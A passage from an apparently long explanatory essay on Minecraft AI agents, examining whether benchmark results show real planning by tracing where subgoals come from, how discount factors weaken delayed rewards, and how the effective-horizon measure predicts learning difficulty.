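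The list is longer partly because it again divides some steps more finely. Mining diamond ore and picking up the diamond are separate milestones here, but only the pickup is on the shorter list. The other additions add real structure. Diamonds now have two uses, since the pickaxe takes three and the sword two. The ingredients for the Eyes come from two independent branches, one from killing a blaze to getting its rod and making blaze powder, and the other from killing an enderman to getting its pearl. These five milestones can come in 10 different orders, which is more than the number of possible orders for all 12 items of the diamond task. The order can matter a good deal, unlike the choice of whether to make sticks or a crafting table first, because each branch involves dangerous fights and a player may be ready for one before the other.

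The best agent combined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a searchable store of its past observations. It completed all 10 diamond milestones in each of three 12,000-step runs, and 16 of the 24 dragon milestones in each of three 36,000-step runs. Without the store, the same model averaged 6.3 milestones on each list, even though the dragon runs had three times as many steps.

These results show that the longer list is harder, but not that its extra choices make it harder. In the charted run, the agent's sixteenth milestone was netherrack, the common rock of the Nether, and the next on the list was killing a blaze. The best agent in the main comparison stopped just before the blaze fight, and the others stopped earlier, averaging between 6 and 12.7 milestones. None of them killed a blaze or an enderman, or got far enough to have to bring the two branches together.

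Building tasks constrain the order of steps even less. If each block has to rest on the one below, a builder can lay a wall three blocks wide and three high in 9! / (3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680 orders. Some are much better than others. For instance, a builder who can only place a block directly in front needs something to stand on to reach the upper rows.

*MinePlanner* (Hill, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns jobs like this into a benchmark for *planners*, programs that take a full description of the world, the possible actions and the goal, and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The benchmark has 15 kinds of task, from walking to a given spot to building a log cabin, each in easy, medium and hard versions. Its world is simpler than the real game, with flat ground, no creatures and no need for tools. The team gave two established planners two hours and 250 gigabytes of memory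 for each task.

Between them, the two planners solved 9 of the 45 tasks, and those nine involved only walking, picking things up or placing a single block. Neither planner solved a hard task or any building task, even a five-block cross. The hard cabin task has 4,066 objects, many of them parts of the surrounding trees and ground that are irrelevant to the goal. The other hard tasks have at most 1,072 objects.

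Much of the planners' trouble with building came from the way the tasks were written, so it is weak evidence that building takes far more planning than finding a diamond. The planners had to treat every block as a separate object and every step to a neighbouring block as a separate action. On the easiest task, walking across an empty field, one planner spent 42 seconds converting the description into a form it could search and 7 milliseconds searching. On most of the other tasks, it ran out of memory during the conversion. These planners would probably fail on the diamond task too if it were written in the same way, with every block of stone between the surface and the ore as an object. The wall would have three steps, one for each row, if it were written like a recipe.

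## Finding out who chose the subgoals

A sequence of subgoals is evidence of an agent's planning only so far as the agent came up with it. To judge a result, take the subgoals one at a time and ask where each came from. There are five usual sources:

1. The designer's code, where a rule or script names the next step.
2. The reward list, which pays the agent for reaching certain items.
3. Human demonstrations by players who already knew the path.
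4. A language model's knowledge of the game, including any text that people put in front of it.
5. The agent's own discovery.

A subgoal often has more than one source. Designers may name an item while recordings of human play determine how many to collect. It helps to identify separately the source of the item, its place in the order, the quantity, and the decision during play to move on. The best evidence comes from experiments that remove or change one source and check whether the sequence stays the same.

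### One policy for each item

In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, Kanervisto and colleagues trained a separate network for each item on the path, so they chose the subgoals before training began. They also chose the quantities, because they rewarded the agent for each piece of a needed item until it had enough. In the best-scoring version, they scripted the crafting too, so the networks only had to learn to find and collect raw materials.

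SEIHAI, the agent that won the 2020 MineRL contest, is a less obvious case because the rules banned hand-written heuristics. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2021) split its task into five subtasks: chopping trees, making a wooden pickaxe, digging stone, making a stone pickaxe and furnace, and searching for everything else. Each subtask has its own policy, and a network called the scheduler decides which one is in control. The team couldn't switch policies at every reward because the first log earns a reward but a wooden pickaxe takes three logs, so the agent would have left the trees too early.

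The team therefore divided recordings of human play into five parts, based on the number of logs and stones the players needed, and trained the scheduler to tell which part a given situation belongs to. The scheduler chooses the next subtask during play without a rule, but it learned to do this by recognising how far the agent has got through subtasks that the designers defined, in the order the human players followed.

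SEIHAI's policy for the stone pickaxe and the furnace is odder still. It picks at random from a set of crafting actions that the team extracted from the recordings. In the official evaluation, the agent collected cobblestone in 72 of 200 episodes, and in 61 of those it went on to make both items. Random choice works here because an agent that keeps trying the right few commands will sooner or later hit both. So an agent can pass two of the twelve milestones without choosing between them at all. (It never got as far as an iron ingot.)

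The organisers of the 2021 contest used rules to try to control where subgoals came from. According to Kanervisto and colleagues' report on the contest, entries in the research track could not use extra rewards or hand-written rules for switching between policies. The organisers also scrambled the observations and actions so that designers couldn't read them. One team, X3, entered both tracks. Its research entry, in which a trained network switched between trained policies, won that track with 76.97 points. Its open-track entry, with hand-written behaviour for everything except chopping trees, scored 442.38. The research track also restricted training, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but an agent can evidently score much higher while making far fewer of the decisions itself.

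Another team, JBR_HSE, cut the human recordings into equal stretches of time and trained one policy to imitate each. A network trained by reinforcement learning then chose between the policies. Each policy did what players tend to do at that point in a game, and nobody had named an item as a subgoal. The entry scored 10.33.

Designers can also build their subgoals into an agent that has a single network. The agent that won the open track had no separate policies, but its designers used their understanding of Minecraft to block some actions at certain moments. They also wrote a more elaborate reward system to guide it through the item dependencies.

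### Human videos, rewards and task labels

VPT's subgoals are harder to trace because two sources overlap. The players in the training videos generally knew how to get from logs to iron, and during reinforcement learning OpenAI rewarded each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. An agent would tend to follow the usual order whether it imitated the players or went after the next reward. Training without the videos failed, so the rewards weren't enough on their own.

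Anyone who builds on VPT inherits these subgoals. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) is a retrospective on a later MineRL contest whose introductory track asked for a diamond shovel. The agent earned a reward at each new crafting stage, and its score was its best result in 20 episodes. One of the VPT models available to the teams already found diamonds in 20% of episodes. If that rate carried over, the chance of at least one diamond in 20 episodes would be

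1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 0.99.

A team could therefore start with the whole path to the diamond and only have to add the shovel.

Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 without human recordings or an adaptive curriculum, a training schedule that changes what the agent practises as it improves. Nobody told the agent that iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, so it had to find this out by trial and error. Among the agents that have reached the diamond, DreamerV3 is the strongest example of the fifth source, the agent's own discovery.

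DreamerV3's designers still helped the agent by choosing which items to reward. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts 262 items that a player can collect in the Overworld, the part of the game where players start, leaving out a few special cases such as items that require trading. The designers rewarded 12 of them. The agent earned nothing for a wooden shovel, for example, so it didn't have to work out that shovels don't lead to diamonds. All 12 rewards were equal, so they didn't tell the agent what order to collect the items in. The order came from the game, where a player needs a pickaxe to collect cobblestone.

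DreamerV3 may collect logs because they eventually lead to a diamond, or just because they earn the next reward. An agent that pursued only the next reward would reach the milestones in much the same order as one that was aiming for the diamond from the start. If the agent failed once the intermediate rewards were removed, that would be weak evidence for either explanation, because delaying the reward also makes learning much harder.

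Another test would be to ask the agent for a different item and see whether its subgoals change to match. Zhu and colleagues point out that VPT and DreamerV3 can't be tested this way because training builds the target into the network's weights. The trained agent has no input for a new goal.

Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, does have such an input. Its training has three phases:

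1. A world model learns from recorded video to predict what will happen next. Some of the video comes with the actions that produced it.
2. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, given a label for the current task. A second output learns to predict the rewards.
3. The policy improves by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitating policy.

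Dreamer 4 never trains in the game itself, so what it learns about the order of items starts from the recordings. The third phase can improve on them, though the penalty limits how far the policy moves.

The subgoals could also come from the task label. The training data has a label for every time step, so the task can change in the middle of an episode. A tester could give the agent the diamond label throughout and leave it to get the earlier items unprompted. The tester could also start with the log label and switch to the next item's label each time the agent succeeds. In that case, the tester chooses the order and the policy carries out a series of shorter tasks. The training method allows either, so it doesn't show whether Dreamer 4 works out its next subtask itself. Anyone who cites its diamonds as evidence of planning should first check which labels it received during the evaluation.

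### Plans from a language model

Language-model agents usually state their subgoals in words, but those words may come from the model, its prompt or a program that runs it.

In Plan4MC, the subgoals come from the researchers, a language model and conventional code. ChatGPT wrote the recipe graph in a format that Yuan and colleagues had shown it, and the code searches the graph to put the skills in order. The code searches again after every skill, using the current inventory, so if the agent fails to get wool, its next plan is to find another sheep. When the team instead made the agent follow its first plan until something failed, its success rate fell from 29.3% to zero on tasks that involve mining stone and from 26.7% to zero on those that involve iron.

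Zhu and colleagues' agent, GITM, has a language model (GPT-3.5) do more of this work, but gives it the answers to many of the questions. To plan for an item, GITM:

1. looks up the item in a collection of recipes and pages from a Minecraft wiki;
2. has the language model fill in a form with the materials and tool that the item requires;
3. repeats this for each material and tool until nothing has any prerequisites;
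4. puts the resulting subgoals in order, with prerequisites first;
5. has the language model choose a list of actions for each subgoal, such as "explore" or "dig down", which hand-written scripts carry out.

The prompt tells the model to use the supplied text rather than rely purely on its own knowledge. Its two worked examples, iron ore and a wooden pickaxe, are both steps toward getting the diamond.

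Zhu and colleagues also tested GITM with parts missing, in 40 ten-minute games for each version. The table shows how often each version obtained three of the items:

| Version | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model and scripts only | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus subgoals | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Plus feedback on failed actions | 77.5% | 20% | 5% |
| Plus recipes and wiki text | 100% | 57.5% | 35% |
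| Plus memory of earlier successes | 100% | 95% | 67.5% |

Breaking the task into subgoals clearly helped, but the agent found no diamonds until it also received feedback. Adding the recipes and wiki text then raised the diamond rate from 5% to 35%. Zhu and colleagues credit this gain to the advice about how deep diamonds lie, which comes from other players. The last gain came from GITM's own play, because the memory stores action lists that worked before. These lists help the agent carry out a subgoal but don't affect which subgoals it pursues. The sizes of the gains also depend on the order in which the team added the parts, so the table can't show how much the wiki text would have helped an agent that already had the memory.

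Voyager relies more on experience. *BAR* (Du, Liao et al., 2025) groups it with agents that build their plans gradually through extensive interaction with the game. But its language model had already been trained on text about the game, so a sensible choice of next item may come from Voyager's own attempts or from a guide someone wrote, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

### Changing the recipes

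Changing the recipes is one way to tell whether an agent is recalling a known recipe order or working out a new one. The recipes in the language model's training text are then wrong, so the agent has to learn the right ones from experience. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* does this with an agent called XENON.

A small language model drafts XENON's initial graph. The draft leaves out some requirements, adds unnecessary ones and includes items that don't exist. Whenever XENON obtains an item, it replaces the draft entry with a record of what the game used up. A failure is harder to learn from, because the agent is told only that it failed. It may have tried to mine something that it has to craft, or had the wrong materials.

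The program separates these causes by counting failures and successes. It rules out an action (mining, crafting or smelting) for an item once that action has failed at least two more times than it has succeeded. If it rules out all three, it treats the list of materials as wrong and writes a new one, based on what the agent needed for items with similar names. Each revision increases the quantities required. After more than three revisions, the program treats the item as one that may not exist and stops requiring it for other items.

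The team tested this in a text-only version of Minecraft, where a valid step always works. They changed the required materials, the valid actions or both. After 3,000 steps, XENON had the correct requirements for about 97% of 67 items, whether or not the team had changed the rules. When the language model had to correct the material requirements itself, with the rest of XENON intact, it got 57% right under the normal rules and 30% when the requirements were altered most. With no corrections to the material requirements, the figures were 53% and 13%.

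XENON can learn recipes that contradict the language model's training text, but a program that counts failures and guesses by analogy does most of this learning. The language model was much worse at it, even when its prompt described the failures. XENON's success is also evidence of discovery more than foresight, since it finds the new recipes by trial and error.

The team gave XENON human-written plans for three goals, including mining a diamond, so it didn't have to discover that path itself. In the full game, XENON succeeded in 64% of attempts in the diamond group with its learned graph and 75% with the true graph. In the group of items that need redstone, another underground mineral, it succeeded in 75% of attempts with the true graph and none with its learned graph. This was partly because XENON's method required large quantities of materials, which its controller couldn't gather. With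 a more capable set of scripts, it learned the requirements for five of the six redstone items.

### Mistakes in ordinary plans

Language models also make mistakes when the recipes are the usual ones. Du and colleagues had models write complete plans for 53 Minecraft tasks and compared them with plans that three experienced players had agreed on. In forward reasoning, the model starts with an empty inventory and adds one step after another. In backward reasoning, it starts with the target and asks what has to come just before. The team's own agent, BAR, mixes the two. The table gives the average number of steps that had to be added, removed or replaced to correct a plan:

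| Task group | Steps in a correct plan | GPT-4 forward | GPT-4 backward | Llama-3-8B forward | Llama-3-8B backward | BAR with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 8.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Iron | 13.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Diamond | 15.9 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| Redstone | 16.1 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 12.4 | 2.9 |
| Gold | 16.9 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.1 |

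Planning backward from the goal halved GPT-4's mistakes on diamond and redstone tasks but made Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, worse in every group. Du and colleagues argue that forward plans go wrong because the early steps are so far from the goal. In their example, a model planning a diamond pickaxe gets as far as crafting sticks and then picks the wrong next step. Backward plans, however, can leave out steps that don't produce a material. One goes straight from making a wooden pickaxe to mining stone, although the player is above ground and has to dig down first. BAR therefore drafts the plan backward, has the model estimate at each step how likely the next few are to be wrong, and replans the doubtful parts forward.

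These results show how well models remember recipes and keep a long list in order. They don't test choosing between plans, because Du and colleagues included only tasks with a unique plan so that each would have a single correct answer. The models tested are also old. GPT-6 Astra, given its store of past observations, passed every diamond milestone, so the order is probably no longer much of an obstacle for the strongest models. Getting the order right is therefore even weaker evidence of planning than it was in 2023.

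### Planning with borrowed subgoals

One might object that human players borrow subgoals too. Most learn the path to a diamond by looking it up, watching a video or asking a friend, and nobody takes this as a sign that they can't plan. Players also read the kind of wiki text that GITM uses.

This is incomplete but correct, because an agent can plan with subgoals that someone else supplied. For example, a person who has memorised all twelve items still has to decide how many logs to take underground, and so does an agent given the same list.

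But the objection doesn't make a borrowed order evidence of planning. People have shown elsewhere in their lives that they can plan, whereas an agent trained on one task could follow a borrowed sequence whether or not it can plan. The evidence has to come from decisions that nobody made for the agent. A tester could take away its pickaxe halfway through, or change a recipe, and see whether it goes back for the right materials. Even then, it matters which part of the system responds. If Plan4MC lost its pickaxe, the search code would write the new plan, and the trained skills would only carry it out.

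## Measuring the delay between action and reward

A player who takes spare logs underground may not need them until several minutes later. For an agent to learn to do this by trial and error, its training has to link chopping the extra logs to a reward that comes thousands of steps later. Working out which earlier actions contributed to a reward is called *credit assignment*. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) lists it among the difficulties of the diamond task. One can therefore also measure a horizon by how much a delayed reward still counts in training, which gives far smaller numbers than 24,000.

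### What a delayed reward is worth

DreamerV3 and VPT don't learn to maximise the plain sum of their rewards. They learn to maximise the *discounted return*,

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + ...

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number slightly below 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so a reward n steps away has a weight of γ^n. Discounting keeps the sum finite. It also makes the return easier to estimate, because the distant future depends heavily on chance and now counts for less.

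The *discount horizon* is the sum of the weights that the discount factor γ gives to rewards at every delay, which equals 1/(1−γ) steps. The *half-life* is the delay that halves a reward's weight, or ln(0.5)/ln(γ) steps. Hafner and colleagues set γ to 0.997 for DreamerV3, which gives a discount horizon of 333 steps (17 seconds at 20 steps per second) and a half-life of 231 steps (about 12 seconds). Baker and colleagues used 0.999 when they trained VPT by reinforcement learning, which gives a discount horizon of 1,000 steps (50 seconds) and a half-life of 693 steps (about 35 seconds).

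The discount horizon isn't a cut-off, since a reward exactly that far away keeps about 37% of its weight. But the weight soon becomes tiny:

| Delay in steps | Time | Weight in DreamerV3 | Weight in VPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 seconds | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 | 1.7 minutes | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 minutes | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12,000 | 10 minutes | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 24,000 | 20 minutes | 5 × 10⁻³² | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

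VPT's training episodes lasted 12,000 steps, so no reward in them could have a weight much below 6 × 10⁻⁶.

A discount horizon in steps has the same flaw as an action count: it depends on how often the agent acts, so it is safer to compare horizons in seconds. At 60 steps a second, VPT's γ of 0.999 would give a horizon of 17 seconds, the same as DreamerV3's γ of 0.997 gives at 20 steps a second. Hafner and colleagues used 0.997 for everything they tested, from Atari games to simulated robots, rather than choosing it for the diamond task.

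### Rewards along the way

Both systems earn rewards along the way, so neither has to learn from a single reward 20 minutes away. DreamerV3 gets one for each of the twelve milestones, and VPT's rewards are denser. Baker and colleagues estimated how many of each item a player would gather on the way to a diamond pickaxe, and split the reward for bulk items into small parts. For example, each of the first 11 pieces of cobblestone earns 1/11 of a point. An agent that collects everything on their list earns 87 separate rewards, worth 24 points in total, before it finds a diamond.

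A reward 2,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.002 in DreamerV3 and 0.14 in VPT, both far larger than 5 × 10⁻³². With a reward of 1 every 2,000 steps, the next reward would account for over 99% of DreamerV3's discounted return and about 86% of VPT's. Both systems would therefore learn mainly from the next reward, and DreamerV3 would learn almost entirely from it.

Real gaps vary widely. A player with planks can make sticks within seconds, while the median times for wooden and stone tools are 1,400 steps apart and the search for a diamond often takes over 10,000. That last gap looks hopeless for DreamerV3, with a weight of 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, but a search has no fixed length. Suppose an agent digging at the right depth has a chance p of 1 in 10,000 of finding a diamond at each step. It will need 10,000 steps on average, but some searches will end within seconds, and these contribute most of the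 discounted reward. The expected weight is

pγ / (1 − γ(1 − p)),

or about 0.03 for DreamerV3 and 0.09 for VPT. Real digging is less regular than this, but an average delay can clearly make a reward look much fainter than it is.

Dreamer 4, the later agent, shortens the delay further. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, it also uses a γ of 0.997, and each of its 20 tasks has its own reward. During the evaluation, its designers set the order of the subtasks by giving it a fixed sequence of task labels that led toward the diamond. Its estimates of future reward depend on the current label, so they don't have to include the diamond's reward while the agent is chopping wood. It found diamonds in 0.7% of 60-minute episodes.

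### How DreamerV3 learns from 0.75 seconds of imagined play

DreamerV3's policy learns from sequences that are far shorter than the gaps between milestones:

1. The algorithm picks a situation from recorded play.
2. The policy and the world model continue it for 15 imagined steps, or 0.75 seconds.
3. A network called the *critic* estimates the discounted return that will follow from each imagined state, including everything after the sequence ends.
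4. The policy becomes more likely to choose actions that led to more than the critic expected, and the critic adjusts its estimates to match the new results.

If an agent earned the same reward at every step, about 96% of its discounted return would lie beyond the first 15 steps, and the critic would have to estimate that share.

The critic also passes credit backward. Once it has learned that standing at a furnace with iron ore and fuel usually leads to an ingot, an imagined sequence that ends there can score well even if it contains no ingot. The critic then raises its estimate for the situation where that sequence began, so other sequences can score well by ending there. Covering 2,000 steps would take more than 130 sequences linked this way. It may take fewer in practice, because the critic also learns from recorded play, and raising its estimate for one situation tends to raise it for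 similar ones. The discount still applies across every link, so the critic can't restore the weight that a reward loses through delay.

VPT has no world model and learns from real play, but it also relies on value estimates. To judge an action, its training compares what happened afterward with what the estimates predicted, and gives later differences less weight. With VPT's settings, this weight halves every 13 steps, or about 0.7 seconds. Imitation learning doesn't train the value estimates, so they started from scratch when reinforcement learning began.

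Hafner and colleagues write that DreamerV3 selects its actions "without lookahead planning". During play, the policy picks each action directly from a summary of what the agent has observed, whereas a chess program with lookahead searches through possible continuations before each move. DreamerV3 imagines continuations only during training, so the 15 steps don't measure how far it looks ahead when it acts. They also don't limit how long its learned behaviour can remain useful, since the critic can connect many short sequences.

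### Whether a short horizon makes an agent short-sighted

An agent with a discount horizon of 17 seconds can still act to get a reward 20 minutes away if that reward is the only one. If one action leads to a diamond in 24,000 steps and every other action leads to nothing, the first is worth 5 × 10⁻³² and the others zero, so the first is best. Discounting also favours the quicker of two routes to the same diamond, which is usually what the designers want.

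Discounting can change the best action when a nearer reward competes with a later one. Baker and colleagues describe a case where this matters. After making a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a table for its next tool, the stone pickaxe, so it is often better to spend a few seconds picking the table up first. In both systems, cobblestone is worth 1 point in total and the stone pickaxe another 1. With invented but plausible delays, the choice looks like this:

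| | Leave the table | Take the table |
|---|---|---|
| Steps until the cobblestone reward | 200 | 300 |
| Steps until the stone pickaxe reward | 1,400 | 800 |
| Discounted return at γ = 0.999 | 1.07 | 1.19 |
| Discounted return at γ = 0.997 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

An agent with VPT's discount factor should take the crafting table. DreamerV3's discount factor gives a shorter horizon, which makes the agent short-sighted in this case. It should leave the table to get the cobblestone only five seconds sooner, even though this delays the pickaxe by 30 seconds.

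DreamerV3 has another nearby reward to consider, because it loses 0.01 points for each heart of health it loses. A milestone worth 1 point has the same weight if it is 77 seconds away. If the agent had to choose, it would be better off saving one heart than reaching a milestone two minutes later. (Hafner and colleagues didn't test whether the health reward helps.)

Bigger rewards for later items can offset some of the discounting. Milani and colleagues report that in the original MineRL contest, the reward generally doubled from one subtask to the next. Each doubling offsets one half-life of delay. A diamond was worth 1,024 times as much as a log, or ten doublings, which would offset less than two minutes of delay with DreamerV3's discount factor.

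Noise can hide a distant reward even when no other reward competes with it. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 5 × 10⁻³² to 1 gives exactly 1, and a neural network's errors are far larger than this rounding error. DreamerV3 scales down large returns but doesn't scale up small ones, because that could amplify noise. Dreamer 4's policy update uses only whether an action did better or worse than expected, not by how much. A tiny reward can therefore still have its full effect on the policy, but only if the estimates are accurate enough to get that direction right.

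The results also show that the discount horizon poorly predicts what an agent can achieve. Hafner and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with the same γ as DreamerV3, 0.997. PPO averaged 5.1 points in Minecraft and never found a diamond, while DreamerV3 averaged 9.1.

### Long plans in imitated behaviour

VPT's behaviour can also reflect plans much longer than 50 seconds. The players in its training videos did some things for a benefit that came only several minutes later. An agent that imitates them can gather materials for a later tool without learning what the materials are for.

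Reinforcement learning could have erased these habits before they led to rewards. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the imitating policy. They reasoned that when all actions seem equally valuable to the agent, it should do what a player would probably do rather than act at random. Distant rewards create this situation because discounting makes the differences between actions too small to detect. The penalty shrank during training to about 13% of its original strength. Without the penalty, the agent never got past logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

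Some of the planning ahead is also built into the rewards. Baker and colleagues rewarded up to eight logs, although the items on their list require only five, because a player might need spare wood for fuel or another crafting table. The agent could therefore earn an immediate reward for preparing for a problem several minutes away, but it rarely collected the extra logs.

### Rewarding only the diamond

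A stronger test would reward the agent only for the diamond. A log would then be valuable only because it eventually leads to a diamond. If an agent learned to find diamonds reliably under these conditions, without demonstrations or written advice, its training must have assigned credit across the whole task. This success still wouldn't show that the agent looks ahead during play, since training with a critic could have built up the sequence one habit at a time. Failure would be hard to interpret, because an agent that never finds a diamond by chance has no reward to learn from.

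The closest published result is from *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher et al., 2020), which rewarded only the diamond but used ten human demonstrations. It set γ to 1, so a reward kept its full weight however late it came. Delay still causes problems with this setting, because methods that learn from their own later estimates, as DreamerV3's critic does, can lose information about a reward as they pass it back to earlier steps. Methods that wait for the final result have noisy estimates, since they have to average over everything else that might have happened.

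Patil and colleagues dealt with the delay by moving the reward. They turned each demonstration into a sequence of events, mostly changes in the inventory, and lined the sequences up with software that biologists use to compare proteins. Events that the successful players had in common stood out. When the agent plays, the program scores how well its events so far match this shared pattern, and each new event earns the change in the score:

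reward for the new event = score after it − score before it.

A correction at the end makes the total equal to the original reward. When the discount factor γ is 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, so moving it doesn't change which policies are best. With discounting, giving part of the reward earlier would make it count for more.

The program then made the events with the largest rewards into subgoals, and the team trained a separate agent for each stretch between them. The complete system obtained a diamond in 0.1% of cases. Its discount horizon is infinite, but VPT, with a horizon of 50 seconds, found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes. The two had very different amounts of training and different interfaces, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discount factor, but a long discount horizon clearly doesn't guarantee success on a long task.

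In *Align-RUDDER*, the game rewarded only the diamond, but the agents learned from intermediate rewards that the program had derived from human play. The result shows that software can find useful subgoals in ten demonstrations. It doesn't show that an agent can learn the value of a log from the reward for a diamond 20 minutes later, and no published run appears to have done so without demonstrations.

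## Calculating how hard the task is to learn

An agent that learns by trial and error must find a reward by chance before it can start learning. Learning can start at once if random play earns a reward every few seconds, but it never starts if random play would need a billion years, even when the task itself takes three seconds. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) introduces a measure of this difficulty, the *effective horizon* or H, to explain why an algorithm masters one game and completely fails to learn another. Roughly, H is how many steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively to find the best next action, if it judges everything after those steps by playing at random.

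### Searching a few steps, then playing at random

Suppose an agent chooses among A actions at each of T steps. There are A^T possible sequences, and if only one of them earns a reward, the agent may have to try nearly all of them. With 3 actions and 50 steps, that is about 7 × 10^23 sequences. Few real tasks are as hard as this worst case, because an agent can usually learn from random play which actions look good.

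An algorithm named GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy) uses these hints. It works in *deterministic* environments, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. To choose its first action, GORP:

1. lists every possible sequence of k actions;
2. plays m episodes for each sequence, taking those k actions and then acting at random until the end;
3. averages the total reward of the m episodes;
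4. finds the sequence with the best average and keeps its first action.

It then moves to the situation this action leads to and repeats the process until it has a fixed list of T actions, one for each step.

GORP plays A^k × m episodes of T steps each to choose one action, and it has T actions to choose, so it takes T²A^k m steps in total. With A = 3, T = 50, k = 2 and m = 10, it plays 90 episodes for each choice and takes 225,000 steps altogether.

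H combines k and m in one number by writing m as a power of A:

H_k = k + log_A(m_k),

where m_k is the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. H is the smallest H_k for any k. GORP then needs T²A^H steps, so H takes the place that T has in the worst case. If k = 2 and m = 10 were the best settings in the example, H would be 2 + log_3(10), or about 4.1, compared with a T of 50.

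For some values of k, no number of random episodes is enough, because random play can be misleading. For example, if a diamond lies across a narrow bridge over lava, a random player who steps onto the bridge nearly always falls in, so stepping onto it looks like a mistake. GORP needs a k large enough to get across before random play begins.

The technical name for a task where k is large enough is *k-QVI-solvable*. QVI stands for Q-value iteration. Let Q¹(s, a) be the reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then plays at random. One round of iteration replaces the first random action with the best one:

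Q²(s, a) = R(s, a) + max over a′ of Q¹(s′, a′),

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the situation that a leads to. After k − 1 rounds, Q^k gives the value of taking a, then the best k − 1 further actions, then playing at random. A task is k-QVI-solvable if an agent that always picks an action with the highest Q^k plays optimally.

### Rare, frequent and late rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues work out H for three simple tasks that differ only in their rewards.

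In the *sparse* task, one exact sequence of actions earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. With 3 actions and 10 steps, an agent that gets the first action right and then plays at random completes the sequence on average once in 3^9, or 19,683, episodes. The right action still has the highest average reward under random play, so k = 1 is enough in principle, but the reward is so rare that GORP has to play about as many episodes as there are sequences left. H is therefore roughly T, the same as in the worst case.

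In the *dense* task, every optimal action immediately earns a reward of 1. A few random episodes are enough to show which first action is best, and H hardly grows with T.

The *delayed* task has the same rewards as the dense one, but the agent receives them all at the end of the episode. H stays as low as before, even though the agent has to take account of a reward T steps away, because GORP plays every episode to its end and adds up the rewards. The study also leaves out discounting.

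The sparse task is therefore hard because a sequence with one mistake earns as little as a sequence with ten, rather than because of delay alone. The agent gets no sign that it is close. A diamond task that rewards only the diamond has the same problem. Rewarding the twelve milestones makes it more like the dense task, although long stretches without reward remain between them.

### A test on 155 environments

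To find out whether H predicts anything about practical algorithms, the team built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 short deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the computer-generated games in Procgen and 33 from the grid puzzles in MiniGrid. A program visited every situation that can arise in each task, up to tens of millions, and recorded the result of every action there. The team could then use these records to calculate quantities that theorists usually only reason about.

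In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent plays optimally if it always picks the action with the highest expected return, assuming it acts randomly afterwards. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that never found a diamond in the DreamerV3 comparison, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of these 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The team then compared several formulas for how much experience a task should require with how much PPO actually needed:

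| Predictor | Rank correlation with PPO's needs | Typical factor by which it is off | Correct on whether PPO succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, which grows as A^T | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10^10 | 63% |
| Number of situations × A × T | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective planning window, T²A^W | 0.69 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 75% |
| Effective horizon, T²A^H | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| What deep Q-learning needed | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

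The *effective planning window*, W, is an older idea and the closest alternative to H. It is the number of steps ahead whose rewards an agent must consider to act optimally. In the delayed task, W is therefore as long as the whole episode, while H stays small.

H is only a formula, but it ranks the tasks by difficulty about as well as another learning algorithm's results do. The scores in the last column make all the predictors look better than they are, because PPO succeeded in 61% of the tasks, so always guessing "success" would score 61%. The worst-case formula scores barely higher than that.

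H is better at distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones than at predicting how much a particular set of extra rewards will help. The team made 77 versions of the grid puzzles with extra rewards to guide the agent, then compared the predicted change in difficulty with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for deep Q-learning. For deep Q-learning, the planning window gave a higher correlation, 0.70.

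The tasks are also much shorter than Minecraft tasks. They last 10 to 200 steps, and some hold each command for many frames. The team's code page, *effective horizon*, lists a version of Pong named "pong_50_fs30", which apparently means 50 steps with each command held for 30 frames. Ordinary Atari experiments run for up to 27,000 steps and hold each command for 3 or 4 frames. The team couldn't calculate H for games of that length and could only run GORP on seven of them. GORP beat both PPO and deep Q-learning in two of the seven games, and one of the two algorithms in another three.

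### The odds of getting one log

Nobody can calculate H for the diamond task, because that requires a record of every situation and the result of every action in it, and Minecraft generates a new landscape for each game. But collecting a single wood log is a good illustration, because doing it with VPT's interface is almost exactly the sparse task.

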